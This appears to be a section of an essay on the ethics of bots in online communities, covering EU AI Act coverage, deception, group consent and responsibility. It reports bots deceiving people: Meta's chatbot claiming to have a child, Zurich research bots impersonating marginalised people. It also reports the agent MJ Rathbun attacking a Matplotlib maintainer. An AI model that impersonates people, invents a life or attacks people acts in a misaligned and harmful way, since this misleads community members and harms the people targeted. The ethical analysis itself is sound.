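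If some members of the gardening group live in the EU, whether the act covers each of its three bots depends on how the bot works. The act does not cover the frost bot, because software that only follows rules written by people does not count as an AI system. The recombining bot is a borderline case, since it learns from members' messages but only by counting words. The LLM bot is an AI system. If the volunteer who runs it simply installed a company's product, the company is the provider and has to build in the disclosure.

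A volunteer who built the LLM bot could count as its provider under the EU AI Act, even if the bot is free. The act's exemption for purely personal, non-professional use covers people who use an AI system and does not mention those who provide one. How regulators would treat a hobbyist is unsettled, though a gardening group's bot is unlikely to be an early target. Playing it safe would take little effort, because Discord's automatic tag and a first message in which the bot identifies itself as an AI would probably satisfy Article 50.

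## The ethical dispute: honesty, consent and responsibility

An operator can label a bot as the law requires and still deceive people with it. The award bot on Reddit introduced itself as a bot and then handed out compliments at random. Oda and colleagues acknowledge "a mild form of deception", both in the praise and in their use of a second account that posed as a person. The worst that happened to a recipient was a false compliment and a one-dollar badge. They did not ask for consent because the experiment depended on realistic conditions, but people have offered the same defence for much more serious deceptions.

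### Is a hidden bot wrong if what it says is true?

If the frost bot in the gardening group posts accurate warnings from an account that looks like a neighbour's, the warnings help everyone who reads them, so it isn't obvious who could complain. Immanuel Kant argued that deceivers use people in a way those people cannot agree to, because the people being deceived don't know what is going on. For example, a member might offer to water the "neighbour's" plants in August without knowing that the neighbour doesn't exist. Lara, the player who took Julia for a person, had much the same objection.

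The best argument against labeling bots is that a label can destroy a real benefit. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports that, in online conversations with students at German universities in 2024, AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when it was labeled as human. If a lonely person feels better after such a conversation, an honest label seems to take away that benefit and give them only an accurate belief in return.

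One reply is that the students presumably valued the closeness because they thought another person felt it too. Another is that an operator who counts only the benefit to the person in the conversation ignores the harm to everyone else. Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016) explain in *Bots as Virtual Confederates* that economists generally forbid deception in experiments, mainly because they worry that people who expect tricks will behave differently in later experiments, including honest ones. Forums have the same problem. Members who have discovered one hidden bot may suspect the next newcomer, even if that newcomer is a person, as AskHistorians has found.

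### Hiding automation and inventing a life

Krafft and colleagues distinguish deception by omission, such as a bot not mentioning that it is automated, from explicit deception. A bot deceives explicitly if it tells somebody it loves them or copies a person's post about an event in their life. The paper even counts upvoting posts at random as explicit deception, since an upvote implies a preference that the bot doesn't have. Surveys it cites found that both economists and study participants consider explicit deception less acceptable than omission.

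In the gardening group, the harm depends on what the hidden frost bot has claimed. If it has only posted temperatures, a member who learns it is a bot can still rely on them. If it has claimed that eggshells saved its dahlias, she has to discard that advice. If it has claimed to have lost a child, members may have written to it about their own losses, and they can't take those messages back.

A bot's invented identity can also wrong people who never read its posts. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Sarah Gilbert of AskHistorians, Michael Zimmer and J. Nathan Matias, lists four parties that the Zurich researchers failed: the people the bots may have manipulated, the forum, the wider research community, and the marginalised groups that the bots impersonated. A bot that argues against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man" misrepresents people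 who may not be in the forum to object.

Jaidka and Ahmed want guidelines to prohibit such impersonation outright, because requiring only disclosure would not stop it. Meta's chatbot, for example, was posting under its own name when it claimed to have a child.

A ban on every invented detail would be too broad, because it would also cover BabyBot's hunger. A useful test, from the philosopher Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978), is whether the deceiver could openly defend the practice to the people it affects. BabyBot's makers announced the fiction, and members played along. A gardening group might even agree to an unlabelled bot that posts the weather, but a support group would be very unlikely to agree to one that makes up bereavements.

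### Who can consent for a group?

People who post in public accept that strangers will read and answer them, so some researchers treat public posts as open to study. Hibbin, Samuel and Derrick (2018), in *From “a Fair Game” to “a Form of Covert Research”*, found that members of British research ethics committees differed widely about consent in such research. Running a bot goes further than reading posts, because the researcher takes part in the discussion. Members also join a forum on its terms, and the rules of r/changemyview banned undisclosed AI text, so its members had reason to expect that they wouldn't meet any.

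Krafft and colleagues propose a stricter standard for research without consent, under which researchers would use hidden bots only on sites where bots are already common. The bots would do only what is ordinary there, so that people face no more risk than in daily life. The weakness of this rule is that it becomes more permissive as other people's bots multiply, so a forum overrun with spam accounts would be an acceptable place for a hidden research bot. Krafft and colleagues also mention a tighter version that would allow such bots only where people know that bots are present.

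Another approach is to ask whoever looks after the community. Samia Hurst recommended this for r/changemyview, and told Horizons that the rule originally applied to rural communities. In *Beyond the Individual*, Zent, Yong and colleagues (2025) found support for a similar approach online. They held nine workshops with 64 people from four communities: Wikipedia, AskHistorians, the health-journal site CaringBridge and InTheRooms, which hosts meetings for people recovering from addiction. Members trusted a few organisers, whom the paper calls "guardians", to make decisions about research for them. All four communities opposed deception. At InTheRooms, people's views on bots in meetings depended on what the bots would record.

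Guardians are there partly to prevent harm to the group, which can be serious even when no individual suffers much. Suppose 200 members of the gardening group each answer two questions a week, and discovering a hidden bot makes each of them answer 10% fewer. The group then gets 40 fewer answers a week, though no single member has lost much.

Such damage can last. Sen and colleagues recount that in 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed code to the volunteers and professionals who maintain Linux, to test how they reviewed it. Zent and colleagues, who work at the same university, later planned to include the Linux community in their workshops, but their contact advised against it because of the harm the university had already done.

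The main objection to group consent is that it would also protect bad groups. Keegan and Matias (2015), in *Actually, It's About Ethics in Computational Social Science*, imagine a community in which some members harass others. An intervention would help the victims by placing burdens on the harassers, who would never agree to it. Even well-meaning communities may want to avoid criticism. Participants in the workshops saw some critical findings as harmful to their community, and Zent and colleagues say their framework works best for research that fits a community's values.

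A partial answer is to require researchers to get permission for what they do inside a community, such as posting or befriending people, but not for studying what is already public. A forum of harassers could then refuse a bot but not block a study of its public posts. This does not settle whether moderators speak for members. The workshop participants probably trusted organisers more than most members do, since organisers helped to recruit them.

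In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub suggests giving the public a say through citizen juries and community boards. In Straub's research on social media experiments, nearly 40% of users valued transparency above every other factor, including the purpose of the research.

### When a member can't decline

Even if a bot is labeled and a moderator has allowed it, some members may not want it to read their messages. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, by Leonardo Borges and Asif Gill, argues that consenting to an agent's presence is different from consenting to its processing of what people write. Borges added an OpenClaw agent to nine group chats with friends, sometimes after asking each member by name and sometimes without asking.

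One friend was hurt that the agent had not reacted to a photo of her baby. She knew the agent was in the chat, but nobody had explained that its memory, which could keep such a photo, belonged to Borges alone. The researchers had the same problem with consent in their own study. Participants had agreed to an interview, and the team asked only later whether it could analyse their chat messages. All 13 said yes, but they were answering a friend, which may have made it harder to refuse.

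If every member had a veto, one person could block a bot that everyone else in a large group wanted. A personal opt-out like BabyBot's is a compromise, although it can't stop other members from quoting the person who opted out. An LLM bot that skips one member's messages may lose track of the conversation, but it seems fairer for the bot to work less well than for that member to leave. Borges and Gill want members to be able to limit an agent regardless of what its builder prefers. They also ask what should happen when three people in a group of five each bring their own agent.

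### Do good causes excuse deception?

Activists have a better reason than most to let bots act for them, because their work can be dangerous. In a 2015 post for Data & Society, the Botivist team suggested that bots could "execute and take responsibility for" dangerous tasks, and asked what would happen if somebody killed a bot. The proposal combines danger and responsibility, but the two need separate answers.

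Posting through a bot can reduce people's risk of being attacked, but whoever built the bot may still be traceable, as some of Rosie's makers in Brazil feared. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that robots should bear no legal or moral responsibility for their actions, because people design and own them. If a bot accuses the wrong politician, it can't make amends, and a person decided how much evidence it needed before posting.

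The danger to activists is a reason to hide who runs a bot, but not to hide that it is a bot. Botivist's accounts were openly labelled as bots. An anonymous operator is hard to hold to account, but Wikipedia's practice of linking each bot to its operator's account suggests a way to manage this. The operator may use a pseudonym, so editors can question them without learning their real identity.

The Zurich team defended deceiving Reddit users by arguing that its work could help communities protect themselves against malicious uses of AI, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

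The legal scholar Michelle Meyer makes the strongest general defence of experiments without consent in a 2015 post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center. She describes an "A/B illusion", in which people object when a company tests a change on some users without asking but accept the same untested change when the company imposes it on everyone. Meyer argues that the experiment is sometimes the more ethical choice. Her argument fits Meta's chatbot, since a trial in a few Facebook groups might have exposed its false claim to have a child before the feature reached many more parents. Keegan and Matias add that managers who never test their interventions have less evidence that they are acting ethically.

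This defence applies to people who would impose the change anyway. The Zurich researchers did not run r/changemyview, and nobody was proposing to fill it with bots. Its members bore the risk, without being asked, so that the public might benefit.

Other researchers have tried partial disclosure. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* explains that full openness was difficult because members of the forums it studied distrust scientists. The team identified each account as a research bot on its profile but not in its messages, and acknowledges that some members may not have realised it was a bot. Members' distrust makes consent hard to get, but it also makes partial disclosure riskier, because someone who finds out late has a new reason to distrust scientists.

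Researchers can often reduce the harm without abandoning the study. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment in which asking people about conspiracy theories increased their belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the survey let people choose between the theory and another explanation.

### Who answers for an agent?

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer, shows how many parties can be involved.

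| Party | In the Matplotlib case | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The anonymous person who set up the agent | Its starting character, blog, standing orders and shutdown |
| Developer | The maker of OpenClaw and the companies behind the models | The software's defaults and the models' safeguards |
| Platform | GitHub | The account that submitted the code |
| Host community | Matplotlib's maintainers | Contribution rules and whether to accept the code |

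The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it may be unfair to blame anyone for what a learning machine does, because neither its maker nor its user can predict it. Rathbun's operator made a similar defence.

But Rathbun's instructions made trouble likely, and an operator could foresee that without foreseeing a particular blog post. The owner of an aggressive dog is likewise responsible for letting it loose, even without knowing whom it will bite.

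Operators can also limit the damage in advance. A friend of Borges tried to talk Borges's agent into committing him to an expensive restaurant bill, but Borges had allowed it to make only small transactions that he had authorised beforehand.

Developers should bear more responsibility when an ordinary user could not have known about a risk, for example because it came from a default setting. In Facebook groups, Meta was the developer, operator and platform at once, so it could not blame another party. Sen and colleagues leave open whether the researchers who make a bot, the platform that hosts it, or both should be liable for harm. A platform can rarely prevent a bot's first bad post, but it can be held responsible for leaving the bot running after complaints.

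A community takes on some responsibility for a bot when it invites the bot or writes its instructions, as the Discord servers that used Botender did. Matplotlib did neither. On Wikipedia, TomWikiAssist claimed responsibility for its sources, but editors who found a mistake would still have needed a person to fix the process that produced it.

### The case against keeping bots out

Strict exclusion avoids many of these problems, but it puts much of the burden on a minority, the kind of trade-off that Keegan and Matias want managers to examine. Someone who finds typing painful or is writing in a third language may depend on AI to take part. Under a rule like Hacker News's ban on AI-edited comments, they must write without help or stay silent, while fluent writers lose almost nothing.

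Moderators can reply that they see only the finished text, so an exception for people who need help would either be open to everyone or force members to reveal a disability to strangers. Wikipedia's exception for basic corrections is fairer because it doesn't require anyone to explain why they need help, but it leaves volunteers with more cases to judge.

Exclusion also keeps out bots that members want. In Borges's chats, one friend insisted that the agent was "one of us". When somebody summoned Meta AI into a chat, another member told it to leave, but Borges's agent stayed. Borges sells such agents and studied his own friends, and his data omit anyone who left a group because of the agent. However, the streamer who hosted BabyBot also asked to keep it, and had nothing to sell.

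Mayberry (2023), in *Will AI Degrade Online Communities?*, takes the middle position that a bot could look things up for a forum if members can tell it from a person, but should stay out of the dialogue. This would suit a support group, where people come for each other's experience, but it would have excluded BabyBot, which regulars enjoyed because it talked. Letting each community decide allows for both, but outvoted members still need a way to keep the bot from reading what they write.
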